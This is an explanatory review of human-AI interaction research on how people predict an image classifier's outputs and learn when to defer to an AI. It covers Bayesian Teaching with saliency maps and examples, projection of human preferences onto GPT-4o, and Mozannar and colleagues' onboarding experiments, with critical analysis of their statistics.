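Yang and colleagues told participants that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. In one trial, participants saw a picture of a barn and chose between "barn" and "flagpole". Those who got the full explanation also saw two other barns, two flagpoles, and a saliency map for each of the five pictures. The map for the original barn highlighted its weathervane more than the building, which hinted at the robot's answer, "flagpole".

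Each participant judged 150 pictures without finding out whether their predictions were right. The AI had labeled 50 of these pictures correctly and 100 incorrectly. When the AI was wrong, participants chose between the true label and the AI's label. When it was right, they chose between the true label and a category that the AI often confused with it.

Yang and colleagues varied the category names, the examples and the saliency maps. Participants saw either the real names or "Category A" and "Category B". They saw no examples, helpful examples with scores above 0.8, or "random" examples. The random sets had scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, so about half of those examples should have pushed the modeled learner toward the wrong prediction. Saliency maps were absent, shown as a colored overlay, or shown by blurring the less important parts of the picture. The researchers ran 15 of the 18 possible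 combinations. They left out the three with neither names nor examples because participants could only have guessed.

The experiment recruited 656 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 25 who spent less than a second on each picture, which left 631. The main comparison was between 66 people who saw real names, helpful examples and maps, and a control group of 76 who saw only the picture and the names. The table also includes an imaginary person who recognizes every picture and always expects the AI to agree.

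| | Control group | Full explanation | Perfect recognition and projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on all pictures | 49.8% | 55.0% | 33% |
| AI errors predicted | 32.5% | 44.0% | 0% |
| Correct AI outputs predicted | 85.3% | 78.9% | 100% |

The explanations increased overall fidelity by about five percentage points (p < 0.0001). People predicted more of the AI's errors and slightly fewer of its correct outputs. But even with the full explanation, they predicted errors less accurately than a coin toss would.

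### Projection or confidence in the AI

The control group's results look like a weaker version of the imaginary person's. Participants did well when the AI was right and badly when it was wrong, as we would expect if they projected their own beliefs. We would also expect this difference to be larger for familiar categories, because someone who can't tell a Norwich terrier from a Border terrier has no firm belief to project. Seven other people had rated whether they could match the names to the pictures in each trial. In the more familiar trials, participants were better at predicting the AI's correct outputs and worse at predicting its errors.

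These results could also come from a belief that the AI is accurate. A person who sees a barn and thinks the AI is usually right will predict "barn", and so will a person who assumes the AI will label the picture as they would. Yang and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought each picture showed. They used the true label instead, which is reasonable for barns but less so for rare dog breeds.

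Questions without a correct answer make it easier to separate the two. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices involving risk, delayed payments, generosity and strategy. Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

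He and colleagues describe a person's prediction as

prediction = ρ · own choice + (1 − ρ) · average human choice + r · b

where b is the AI's choice minus the average human choice. Someone with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1. A higher ρ means that people project their own preferences, and a lower r means that they expect the AI to choose like people in general.

Suppose people invest an average of $50 out of $100 in a risky asset and the AI invests $80. If ρ is 0.4 and r is 0.2, a cautious person who would invest $20 predicts that the AI will invest $44. A bold person who would invest $90 predicts $72 for the same choice.

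He and colleagues found both kinds of projection. In every problem, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. People's predictions were also highly correlated with their own choices. People projected their own choices onto the AI about as much as onto other people. The researchers found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI projected less or predicted it more accurately.

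This is good evidence that projection exists apart from any confidence in the AI's accuracy. But it comes from economic decisions, and people may think a chatbot acting for them is more likely to share their tastes than an image classifier is. Newer models may also choose more like people than GPT-4o did. He and colleagues expect people to go on projecting their personal preferences for longer, because people with different preferences would still make different predictions about the same model. They showed participants no examples of the AI's choices, so it is unclear how much teaching would help.

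### Which part of the explanation mattered

If the learner model predicted people well, people who saw higher-scoring examples should have predicted the AI better. Among the 419 people who saw examples, this was true when the AI was right. The odds of a correct prediction roughly doubled between a score of 0 and a score of 1 (coefficient 0.77). When the AI was wrong, the score did not predict people's performance (coefficient −0.01, p = 0.89).

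The learner model's similarity to the AI may be the reason. If the AI mistakes a barn for a flagpole, a learner model built from the same network is probably already close to making that mistake, and four well-chosen photos can be enough to produce it. A person still sees a barn after viewing the photos. Yang and colleagues found that people and the network had trouble with the same categories, which supports using the network as a stand-in for people. But that finding concerns how people recognize pictures, and the learner model also has to represent what they expect the AI to do.

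People predicted the AI better with helpful examples than with random ones when it was right, but the difference was not significant when it was wrong (p = 0.08). This comparison makes the helpful examples look better than they would against ordinary random photos, because many of the random sets pointed toward the wrong answer by design. Having examples of either kind, rather than none, made no significant difference whether the AI was right (−0.13, p = 0.11) or wrong (0.02, p = 0.49).

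A rough calculation suggests that, when the AI was right, most of the gap between the helpful and random groups came from random examples misleading people. The two groups were 0.77 apart and together averaged 0.13 below the groups without examples, so helpful examples would have added about 0.25 and random ones subtracted about 0.5. These estimates are only approximate, because the 0.77 and 0.13 come from separate analyses and the 0.13 could be due to chance.

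In a separate test, 74 people saw pairs of examples and chose the pair they thought had influenced the AI more. They chose the helpful pair over a random one 53 percent of the time, and over a deliberately misleading one 64 percent of the time. This also suggests that the learner model was better at identifying bad examples than especially good ones.

The saliency maps helped people predict the AI's errors (0.43) but made them worse at predicting its correct outputs (−0.56). People who saw maps were less likely to choose the true label, whether or not the AI had made an error. This effect was stronger for familiar categories, where people could more easily notice that a map highlighted something irrelevant.

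In the main comparison, the control group predicted an error for 32.5 percent of the pictures the AI got wrong and 14.7 percent of those it got right. With the full explanation, these figures were 44.0 and 21.1 percent. In the control group, the odds of predicting an error were 2.8 times as high for pictures the AI got wrong as for those it got right. With the full explanation, they were 2.9 times as high. By this calculation, the explanations made people expect more errors but hardly improved their ability to tell which pictures the AI had got wrong. Simply telling participants that the AI was wrong two times out of three might have had a similar effect.

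The maps could also reveal the AI's answer. Yang and colleagues made each picture's map for the label the AI had chosen, and picked the helpful examples to support that label. A system that can produce these explanations already has the AI's answer and could just display it. The experiment measures how well an explanation conveys one answer, but doesn't show whether people could predict the AI on a new picture without help.

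Researchers can measure that by showing explanations during training and removing them for the test. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes such an experiment, in which 1,150 people studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. During training, one group saw maps explaining the classifier, another saw no maps, and a third saw maps of regions that stand out visually, whether or not the classifier used them. The third group was worse at predicting the classifier than the group that saw no maps. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a similar design, with graphs of data over time that are highlighted during training but not during the test. It varies how much the highlighted region overlaps with the region that determined the AI's answer, from 100 percent down to 55 percent.

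### When the AI is usually right

Yang and colleagues argue in their work on the theory that an explanation can't improve a belief that is already correct, so researchers should test explanations where people are mistaken about the AI. This is why the experiment included so many errors. But few people would rely on a classifier that is wrong two times out of three, and the share of errors determines whether explanations help overall.

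Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time and people predict its errors and correct outputs at the same rates as in the experiment. Simple arithmetic gives their overall fidelity:

Control group: 0.9 × 85.3 + 0.1 × 32.5 = 80.0 percent

Full explanation: 0.9 × 78.9 + 0.1 × 44.0 = 75.4 percent

The explanations would now lower fidelity by almost five percentage points. Someone who recognized every picture and always expected the AI to be right would reach 90 percent.

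To find the break-even point, let p be the share of errors. The explanations gain 11.5 points on errors and lose 6.4 points on correct outputs, so the two effects cancel when

11.5 · p = 6.4 · (1 − p)

which gives a p of about 0.36. The explanations increase overall fidelity only if the AI is wrong in more than about 36 percent of cases.

This figure is quite uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of correct outputs that people predicted with the full explanation runs from 71.6 to 84.8 percent. If the other rates stayed the same, the break-even point would be 54 percent at one end of that range and 4 percent at the other.

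The rates themselves might also change with a better AI. Participants received no feedback, so they had little chance to learn how often the robot was wrong. People who worked with a reliable AI and saw its results would probably learn to expect fewer errors. They might then ignore strange-looking maps, which would reduce both the loss on correct outputs and the gain on errors.

The pictures would be different too. Yang and colleagues deliberately included categories that were very easy, very hard or confusing for the AI. If a better AI mostly failed on pictures that people also misread, projection would sometimes lead people to predict its errors correctly. If its few remaining errors were unlike human ones, people might predict even fewer of them than the control group did.

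A loss in overall fidelity may still be acceptable if errors are harmful. In 1,000 cases with 100 errors, the explanations would lead people to predict about 11 more of the errors and to wrongly suspect about 57 more correct outputs. This would be worthwhile if missing an error did more than five times as much harm as doubting a correct output, as it often might in medicine.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

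In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) applied Bayesian Teaching to an AI that looks for pneumothorax, which is air that has collected between the lung and the chest wall. Their participants were seven radiology residents and one medical student.

The AI first estimates the probability that each pixel of an X-ray shows pneumothorax. It then classifies the whole image by how many pixels have a high probability. The modeled learner had the same structure, but it had to infer the four numbers that govern this decision from four example X-rays. The teacher tried 10,000 sets, each with one correct positive diagnosis, one correct negative, one false alarm and one missed case. It chose among the sets that made the learner almost certain to agree with the AI.

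Participants first diagnosed an X-ray themselves. They then saw the four examples, with the true diagnosis and the AI's diagnosis for each, and a saliency map of the original X-ray. Finally, they predicted the AI's diagnosis and found out whether they were right. On average, they predicted six of the eight AI diagnoses correctly, and nobody got fewer than five. The AI was wrong on four of the eight X-rays, so someone who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed the AI agreed would have predicted only four correctly.

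The radiologists' predictions followed the AI's answers even after Folke and colleagues accounted for the radiologists' own diagnoses, so the radiologists weren't just assuming the AI would agree with them. But nobody made predictions without explanations, so there is no baseline for the six out of eight. The maps in this experiment also revealed much of the answer, because they showed the pixel probabilities that the AI used to make its decision. A radiologist who saw a large bright area could guess the answer without learning anything from the examples.

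The second part of the experiment did vary whether participants saw examples. They saw examples and a map in one set of eight cases and only a map in the other. In each case, they saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether to certify the AI for similar X-rays. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. In 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications, participants gave their agreement with the AI as a reason, so they had probably misread the X-ray themselves. The examples made no reliable difference. Only a large effect would have shown up with eight participants, but the experiment provides no evidence that choosing examples with Bayesian Teaching helped.

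### How people read a saliency map

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) acknowledge that the 2021 learner model's predictions correlated only weakly with what people did. They also note that the model left out the earlier study's argument that people think about an AI as they think about other people. They build this idea into a new model for saliency maps.

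The modeled person starts out projecting their own beliefs. They then compare the saliency map with the regions they would have marked themselves to justify each label. The probability that they predict label c for a picture x with a map e is

P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) · e^(−λ(1 − s))

P(c | x) is the person's expectation without a map. The similarity s between the AI's map and the person's own map for that label ranges from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much a poor match counts against a label. (The e raised to a power is the usual mathematical constant.)

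Suppose people give "barn" a probability of 80 percent before they see the AI's map. The map mostly covers the weathervane, so its similarity is 0.8 to the region they would mark for "flagpole" and 0.3 to the region they would mark for "barn". With λ = 4, the probability they give "flagpole" rises from 20 to 65 percent. If the map had covered the whole barn, they would have become more certain of "barn", even if the AI had answered "flagpole".

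The researchers used different people to measure each part of the model. They used 89 pictures, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. A group of 41 people predicted the AI's labels without maps, and their answers provided the initial expectations. Two other groups, of 65 and 72 people, drew around the regions they considered important for the true label or for the alternative. Another 46 people made predictions with the AI's maps, and the researchers compared their answers with the model's.

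Without maps, people expected the AI to be right on 73 percent of the pictures, but it was right on only a third. The model's predictions of fidelity for each picture had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the actual results. However, the model started from the control group's answers, which alone would capture much of the difference between the pictures. Adding the maps improved the predictions (p = 0.006), which is a better test of the model than the correlation. The model also did better than versions that measured similarity pixel by pixel or in which a closer match did not always count in a label's favor.

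The maps raised fidelity by 8 percentage points on average but lowered it on 33 of the 89 pictures. The model captured both the gains and the losses, although it had no information about which pictures the AI had got wrong. In the 2021 study, the examples' scores predicted people's performance only when the AI was right.

The new experiment is also more encouraging about whether maps help people recognize errors. With maps, fidelity rose from about 33 to 47 percent on the AI's errors and fell from about 86 to 83 percent on its correct outputs. By the same calculation as before, maps raised the odds ratio from 3.0 to 4.3, where the ratio compares the odds that people predicted an error when the AI was wrong with the odds when it was right. At these rates, maps would increase overall fidelity if the AI were wrong in more than about 18 percent of cases, half the earlier figure. For an AI that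 is right 90 percent of the time, they would still lower it slightly, from 80.7 to 79.4 percent. But the three-point loss on correct outputs is within the margin of error, so the true break-even point could be lower.

Yang and colleagues suggest using the model to find promising maps before testing them on people. They did not try this, so it is unclear whether people would learn more from maps chosen this way. The model also needs human drawings for every picture and label, which makes it impractical for thousands of images unless a program can imitate the drawings.

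In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) model how people use explanations to predict the decisions an AI makes from tables of data. An explanation might list how much each column contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers modeled several strategies people might use, rather than assuming that everyone reasons the same way, and compared each with human decisions. They then used the fitted model to explore questions that would be expensive to study with people.

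*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) also uses neural networks as stand-ins for people, in this case AI models that process both text and images. One of its tests recreates an experiment in which people learned to predict blood alcohol content from examples with one of three kinds of explanation. For 13 of the 14 models, the results correlated positively with how well people had learned from each kind, and eight models ranked all three in the same order as people did. A model guessing at random would get this order right one time in six, so eight out of 14 is better than chance. But ranking three kinds of explanation is much easier than picking the best of a million sets of photos, as the learner model in Bayesian Teaching must do.

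## Choosing examples that show when to defer to an AI

Yang and colleagues' method requires new examples for every picture, but people who use an AI all day don't have time to study four photos before each decision. Mozannar and colleagues instead taught people once, in advance. Participants worked through nine questions with an AI and wrote down what they had learned. They then answered 15 new questions, deciding each time whether to let the AI answer.

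A program could make that decision instead, using records of where the person and the AI go wrong to assign each new case to whichever is less likely to err. Researchers call this learning to defer. Mozannar and colleagues give several reasons for teaching the person anyway. Laws may forbid a machine from making the final decision in high-stakes cases. A doctor may know something about a patient that the AI doesn't, or may be less accurate than usual on a crowded day. Someone who makes the final decision can take such things into account, and may also notice when the AI begins to fail in unexpected ways.

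### A habit with local exceptions

The modeled person starts with a habit, g₀, that determines whether they defer in any given case. For example, they might defer whenever they are unsure of their own answer. Each teaching example adds an exception to the habit. The person remembers the example zᵢ, the right decision rᵢ (1 for deferring and 0 for not deferring), and a threshold γᵢ for how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply.

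When a new case z comes along, the person recalls every example that is similar enough:

B(z) = { i : K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ }

K measures how similar two cases are. If B(z) is empty, the person follows the habit. Otherwise, each example in B(z) counts toward one decision, weighted by its similarity to the new case, and the person chooses the decision with the larger total. Mozannar and colleagues call γᵢ a radius, but it is a minimum similarity, so a higher γᵢ means a smaller region.

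Suppose someone has learned not to defer on a question about flowers, with γ = 0.7, and to defer on a question about rocks, with γ = 0.6. A new question about plant fossils has a similarity of 0.75 to the flower question and 0.9 to the rock question. Both similarities exceed their γ values, so both lessons apply, and the person defers because the rock question is more similar. A question about moss has similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, so only the flower lesson applies and the person answers it themselves. A question about soccer resembles neither example, so the person decides whether to defer as they did before the lessons.

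Like Patil and colleagues' model, this one draws on Giguère and Love's work on memory. But its learner retrieves every relevant example each time, rather than a few chosen partly at random.

The teacher sets rᵢ to 1 if the person's expected loss on a case is at least as large as the AI's. This takes only an estimate of how often the person errs on cases of that kind, which could come from their past decisions, and not their actual answers. For K, Mozannar and colleagues suggest a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar numbers for similar texts. The model also assumes that people learn about the AI but get no better at the task themselves.

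### Choosing an example together with its region

At each step, the teacher greedily chooses both an example and a region around it. It tries every case in its collection with every possible region around that case, then adds the pair that most reduces the modeled person's total loss. The number of regions is finite because the edge of each one runs through another case in the collection.

Suppose the teacher considers a question about a plant that the AI gets wrong. The most similar questions in the collection are about a flower (0.95), a shrub (0.9) and a tree (0.85), and the AI gets these wrong too. The next most similar are about a river (0.8) and a mineral (0.75), and the AI gets these right. If the person can answer all of these questions, the lesson "answer this kind yourself" should cover the flower, shrub and tree but not the river or mineral, so the teacher sets γ to 0.8.

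A consistency constraint requires at least a share α of the cases in a region to call for the same decision as the example at its center. With α = 1, which Mozannar and colleagues call "consistent radius", the plant region must stop before the river. With α = 0.8, it could include the river, because four of its five cases would still agree. With α = 0, which they call "double greedy", there is no constraint, though the teacher still has no reason to pick a region that makes the person's decisions worse overall. Regions that mix decisions can cover more cases per example, but people may find it harder to see what the cases have in common.

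For α = 1, Mozannar and colleagues prove that m greedy examples lead to a loss of at most

L(greedy set) ≤ (1 − 1/e) · L(best set) + (1/e) · L(no examples)

where the best set also has m examples. If the person's habit leads to a loss of 20 and the best possible set would reduce it to 8, the limit is

0.632 · 8 + 0.368 · 20 ≈ 12.4

So the greedy set removes at least 7.6 of the 12 points that the best set would remove, which is the usual 63 percent.

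The proof needs α = 1 because mixed regions can break diminishing returns, the property that defines a submodular benefit. Suppose the person's habit already leads to the right decision about rivers, so an example about rivers is useless at first. If a plant example with a mixed region then leads the person to wrongly stop deferring on rivers, the river example becomes useful because it corrects that mistake. Its benefit has increased as the teaching set grew, which submodularity rules out.

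Real people, whom the guarantee doesn't cover, decide for themselves how far to apply a lesson, and the teacher can't observe what they decide.

### From one question to a written rule

To influence that decision, Mozannar and colleagues teach each example in four steps. They illustrate this with a passage about two plant genera, Nothoscordum and Callirhoe, and the question of which is native to more continents.

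The person first answers the question or presses a button to let the AI answer. They then find out whether they were right and see the AI's answer. Finally, they see a description of the region, made up of ten typical words, such as "shrubs" and "flowering", and a contrasting pair of questions. One is the least similar case still inside the region, and the other is the first case left out, on the region's edge. In this example, the inside question is about a chemical in clementines, which the AI gets wrong, and the outside question is about an aquifer in Nebraska, which it gets right. The two questions always call for opposite decisions, because otherwise the region could have extended further.

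Finally, the person writes a rule in their own words. The paper's example is that the AI is bad at chemistry and flowers but not at geology or geography. These rules stay on the screen during the test.

The difficulty with a contrasting pair is more that its two questions differ in too many ways than that they are too alike. Someone who sees a question about clementines paired with one about aquifers could conclude that the AI fails on plants, food, chemistry or anything alive. The list of typical words is meant to narrow this down. Patil and colleagues found that people learned little from lines at the edge of a category, and a contrasting pair also sits at the edge of a region. But their lines were nearly the same length, while two questions can be about equally similar to a third and still be very different from each other.

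### Simulated people who fit the model

Mozannar and colleagues first taught simulated people who followed the learner model. Passages fell into 15 groups by content, and the person and the AI each had a randomly drawn chance of error for each group. An ideal decision-maker would know all these chances and always rely on whichever was less likely to be wrong. The table shows how many percentage points team accuracy fell short of this ideal after 30 examples chosen with the double greedy version, and in two untaught cases.

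| Condition | Gap to the ideal |
|---|---|
| Teacher has full information | 6.4 |
| Teacher doesn't know the person's habit | 6.9 |
| Person applies lessons too widely or too narrowly | 9.7 |
| Teacher doesn't know the person's errors | 13.5 |
| All three problems together | 15.1 |
| No teaching, person follows habit | 16.7 |
| Person never defers | 19.8 |

With full information, teaching closed about ten points of the gap. Without knowledge of the person's own errors, it closed only about three, and that result was unstable (±5.1). Not knowing the habit did almost no harm. This makes sense because a teacher who is wrong about the habit wastes some examples on things the person already does right, while one who is wrong about the person's errors can teach the wrong decision.

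The teacher in these tests had to use coin flips in place of the missing information, and even a rough estimate would have been much better. Mozannar and colleagues saw no noticeable loss when they gave the teacher error rates that were off by up to 25 percentage points. For example, if someone gets 40 percent of history questions wrong, the estimate could be anywhere from 15 to 65 percent.

The paper is less clear about what kind of person the table represents. The text describes this person as more accurate than the AI but too ready to defer. Under the settings printed with the corresponding plot, however, the person is less accurate than the AI and defers too little. Their average error rate is 67 percent, against 50 percent for the AI, and they defer only when their own chance of error is above 90 percent.

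In the same setting, the consistent version of the method beat several other ways of choosing examples, including picking them at random and picking them only to show where the AI errs. The latter doesn't account for the fact that the person may be no better than the AI on the cases where it fails. In another simulation, the task was to sort photos into ten classes, and the simulated expert was perfect on six and guessed on the other four. Four examples chosen by the double greedy method raised accuracy from 91.0 to 96.3 percent.

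These simulations test the algorithm, but not whether real people behave like the simulated person. In every condition in the table, the simulated person also judges similarity the same way the teacher does. The simulated person may apply a lesson too widely, but only to questions that the teacher also considers close to the example.

### An AI that fails by topic

For the experiment with people, Mozannar and colleagues used HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed one supporting sentence from each passage to make the task harder and give people a reason to use the AI. The passage always contained the answer, but readers could not always identify it.

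They had wanted to teach people about a real AI, but when they analyzed the mistakes of SAE-large, one of the best programs for these questions at the time, they found only a few small error regions. So they simulated an AI, which also let them check whether people's rules were correct. They sorted the passages into 11 topics by their embeddings and, for each topic, chose at random whether the AI would always be right or always be wrong.

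The teacher used the consistent version of the algorithm to choose the nine examples, without information about the participants' errors or habits. In MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?*, Mozannar describes a method that begins by learning an expert's biases and strengths from their past decisions, a step the experiment skipped. According to the simulations, skipping it should have removed most of the benefit, although those simulations used the other version of the algorithm.

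The design of the AI probably made the omission less harmful. Nobody can lose by deferring to an AI that is always right, or gain by deferring to one that is always wrong, so the best decision is nearly the same for everyone. In the simulations, the AI's chance of error could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the best decision depended more on the person.

Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned 50 to each of three groups. All began with a two-question tutorial.

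One group went through all four steps for each of the nine examples. A second group saw 18 examples selected with LIME, a program that estimates which words most affected an AI's answer. They solved the first nine, with highlighted words, feedback and a written rule for each, and looked at the other nine without solving them. The third group had no lesson but, unlike the first two, could see the AI's answer to every test question before deciding whether to use it.

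Everyone then answered 15 questions without feedback. For each person, the AI was right on seven and wrong on eight. The score was F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "New York City" and someone marks "New York", both marked words are correct but one of the answer's three words is missing, so the F1 is 80 percent.

| | Taught with all four steps | Taught with LIME | Untaught, AI's answers visible |
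|---|---|---|---|
| Overall F1 | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| F1 on deferred questions | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| F1 on questions people answered | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Share of questions deferred | 55% | 45% | 49% |

### What the taught group got better at

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that teaching helped people know when not to defer, but not when to defer. People who completed the four steps scored about ten points higher on the questions they answered themselves than either other group, and both differences were significant. On questions they deferred to the AI, they scored seven points lower than the untaught group, a difference that was barely significant.

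The AI was right on seven of 15 questions, so someone who deferred to it at random would have a deferred score of 46.7 percent on average. The taught group's deferred score was 50.7 percent, which is not clearly better, because its 95 percent confidence interval (46.0 to 55.4) includes the score for random deferral.

Based on the deferral rates, the AI would have been right on roughly 42 percent of the questions the taught group kept for itself and roughly 36 percent of those the untaught group kept. The taught group was therefore no better at keeping the questions the AI would get wrong, but its own answers to the questions it kept were more often correct.

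Practice could explain part of this, since the taught group had solved nine more questions and seen the correct answers. That would contradict the model's assumption that people's skill stays fixed. But practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the LIME group had also solved nine questions with feedback, and its own answers were no more accurate than the untaught group's.

The button may also have caused part of the difference. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people in the untaught group sometimes worked out an answer, saw that the AI agreed, and pressed the button because it was easier than marking the words by hand. Those questions counted as deferred and were probably among the easier ones, so this would raise the untaught group's score on deferred questions and lower its score on the rest. The taught groups couldn't do this because they never saw the AI's answer.

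The overall scores don't have this problem, and they were nearly equal for the two groups. In MIT News, Mozannar draws the stronger conclusion that people who were taught can simulate the AI's answer as well as if they had seen it. But nobody in the experiment had to predict the AI's answer, and knowing its weak topics isn't enough to do so. People who see the answer can also catch errors by checking it against the passage, so the two groups could have reached similar scores in different ways.

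The finding that the two groups did about equally well is also imprecise, because each group had only 50 people. Judging from the confidence intervals, the true difference could range from about four points in favor of the untaught group to five points in favor of the taught one.

The comparison also does not measure how much teaching helps. That would require an untaught group that could not see the answers, or a taught group that could, as users of most real systems can. Mozannar and colleagues hid the answers on purpose so that people would have to rely on what they had learned. This is a good way to study the lessons on their own, but it gave the untaught group an advantage, because only they could see the answers.

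Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, later credited the 2021 method with a 5 percent improvement. Two differences in the results are about five points, one between the taught group and the LIME group, and the other between the untaught group and the taught people who wrote correct rules. The taught group as a whole scored 0.6 points higher than the untaught group.

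### Whether the choice of examples mattered

The 5.3-point difference between the two taught groups is the best evidence that one kind of lesson was better than another. It is probably not due to chance, since the confidence intervals imply a p-value of about 0.03. But the groups differed in more than their examples. The LIME group had no contrasting pairs or list of typical words, and saw twice as many examples, half of them without having to solve anything. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of greedy selection from the effect of the explanations.

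To isolate the effect of how the examples were chosen, researchers could take another group through the same four steps with nine random examples. There is some reason to expect a difference, because nine random questions would cover only about six of the 11 topics on average if all topics were equally common. But any method that avoided repeating topics could cover nine, even without a model of the learner.

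Examples from nine of the eleven topics reduce the 2,048 possible patterns to four, since the AI could still be always right or always wrong on each of the other two. Whether it was right or wrong on a topic was set at random, independently of the other topics, so the nine lessons couldn't help people guess about the two untaught ones. The best they could do on those was follow their habits, as the model predicts.

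### Half of the people wrote the right rules

The AI's behavior depended only on the topic, so a correct rule had to say whether the AI was good or bad at a given topic. Mozannar and colleagues read everyone's rules without knowing their test scores. In the group that went through all four steps, 25 of 50 people had found the right lessons, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group (p = 0.02).

Of the other 25 people in the first group, 14 wrote rules about the type of question or answer, or rules that were too broad or too narrow. For example, some wrote that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good at questions about a narrower group, such as musicians. The remaining 11 wrote rules that the researchers couldn't make sense of.

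The 14 show two kinds of learner mismatch. People who went from musicians to people in general had applied the lesson to too large a region, which the simulations had allowed for with their noisy radius. People who wrote about question types were using another kind of similarity. They may have seen two questions that asked for a date as alike even if one was about soccer and the other about politics. The teacher had measured similarity by the content of the passage, so for these people its regions were the wrong shape as well as the wrong size. The simulations had not tested this second mismatch. Mac Aodha and colleagues had a similar problem with Chinese characters, which their neural network and their students grouped differently.

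People with correct rules did better on the test. The table compares them with the rest of the group that went through all four steps.

| | Correct rules | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overall F1 | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| F1 on deferred questions | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| F1 on questions people answered | 73.9 | 60.6 |
| Minutes per question | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The nine-point difference in overall F1 is significant (p = 0.01). Mozannar concludes in MIT News that people who are taught effectively do better than they would if given the AI's answers, since 62.8 is higher than the untaught group's 57.6.

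But although workers were randomly assigned to be taught, those who wrote a correct rule were not a random sample of the taught group. Careful readers are more likely both to notice what the examples have in common and to find the answer in a difficult passage. Suppose that half of all the workers were careful readers who would score 63 with or without a lesson, and that the other half would score 53 either way. The taught and untaught groups would then both average 58, and the careful readers in the taught group would be the ones who wrote correct rules. These numbers are very close to the real ones, so the results are compatible with the lessons having improved no one's score.

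Other details also fit this explanation. People with correct rules worked faster, and they had a much larger lead on the questions they answered themselves (13 points) than on those they deferred (3 points). If the rules had mainly helped them judge the AI, one would expect a clearer difference in what they deferred. The rules may still have helped, since knowing the AI's weak topics could also help people choose which questions to spend effort on. The researchers did not measure how well people did without the AI. A short test before the lesson would have helped settle the matter by letting them compare people who started out equally skilled.

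### Knowing a rule and not following it

If the AI is always right on soccer and always wrong on flowers, someone who follows correct rules should defer only when the AI is right, except on the untaught topics. People with correct rules deferred on about eight of the 15 questions, and the AI was wrong on nearly four of those. The two untaught topics can't easily account for all of these errors, because fewer than three questions would have come from them if the test questions were spread evenly over the topics. Mozannar and colleagues also take the low score on deferred questions as a sign that people often didn't follow their own rules, and in MIT News Mozannar leaves open why.

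This can't happen in the learner model, because a person who has learned the right decision for a region applies it to every case there unless other examples outweigh it. The model has no separate step between believing that the AI fails on flowers and deciding whether to defer to it on a question about flowers.

One possible reason is that people didn't recognize a passage's topic. A passage about a botanist who played soccer could fall under two rules or neither. The topics also came from a program that grouped embeddings, not from categories people use. Memory is a less likely cause, because everyone could see their rules on the screen during the test.

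Some of the mistaken deferrals may not have harmed people's results. The researchers had removed a sentence from each passage, so even a careful reader couldn't answer some of the questions. On such a question, people could defer even though they knew the AI was bad at the topic, because their own guess would probably be wrong too and marking an answer takes longer. This even fits the definition of the right decision, under which people should defer when they and the AI are equally likely to err. A low score on deferred questions may therefore overstate how often people acted against their own interests.

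It would be more informative to count how often each person pressed the button on a topic they had described as weak in their own rule, and to ask them on each question which rule they thought applied. If people named the right rule and still deferred, better examples would be unlikely to help them. If they named the wrong rule or none, they would be failing to recognize the region, and a clearer description might fix that. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues worked on the description by having a language model write the rules that half of these participants had failed to find.

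## Teaching an AI's weak areas in words

A teacher who already knows where an AI fails can tell people directly instead of leaving them to work it out from examples. IntegrAI, an algorithm Mozannar and colleagues published in 2023, finds groups of cases in which people rely on an AI too much or too little, and a language model then writes a description of each group. People taught with these descriptions might learn to rely on the AI for marketing questions and ignore it for calculations.

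As in the 2021 model, the modeled person has a habit of using or ignoring the AI, and each rule overrides that habit in one region. Where several regions overlap, the person now follows the majority of the rules. The main new assumption is that people can tell from a description which cases it covers.

### Measuring the habit and finding the regions

In the 2021 experiment, the examples were chosen without any information about how participants behaved. This time, Mozannar and colleagues collected that information first. Twenty-five people judged whether blurred photos taken from a car showed a traffic light, first alone and then with the help of an object-detection program, whose answer they could accept by pressing a button. They were asked not to press it if they had reached the same answer by themselves.

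This produced 400 images with both a human answer and a record of whether someone had used the AI. The researchers trained another program on these records to estimate what people would do on the remaining images. The estimate describes the 25 people as a group, so everyone gets the same lesson, including people with unusual habits.

A region N is worth teaching if its rule would prevent errors that the habit leads to:

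gain(N) = Σ [loss under the habit − loss under the rule]

The sum covers all the cases in the region. Suppose a region contains 40 photos of highways at night. People would ignore the AI on all of them and get 12 wrong, while the AI would get 5 wrong. The rule "use the AI" then has a gain of 7. If people already used the AI on these photos, the same rule would have a gain of 0, even though the AI makes fewer mistakes than they would on their own.

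The teacher again measures similarity with embeddings. For photos, these come from CLIP, a neural network that puts images and sentences in the same embedding space. Each region has a center, a radius and a weight for every dimension. IntegrAI can put the center anywhere and learn the weights, whereas the 2021 method had to center each region on an actual case and used a fixed measure of similarity. The space also includes the AI's answer, so a region could consist mostly of photos in which the AI reports no traffic light.

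Each region also has to meet three requirements:

- It must be neither too small nor too large. In one simulation, the limits were 1 and 20 percent of all cases.
- A minimum share of its cases, 80 percent in the same simulation, must call for the same decision.
- Its gain must exceed a set minimum.

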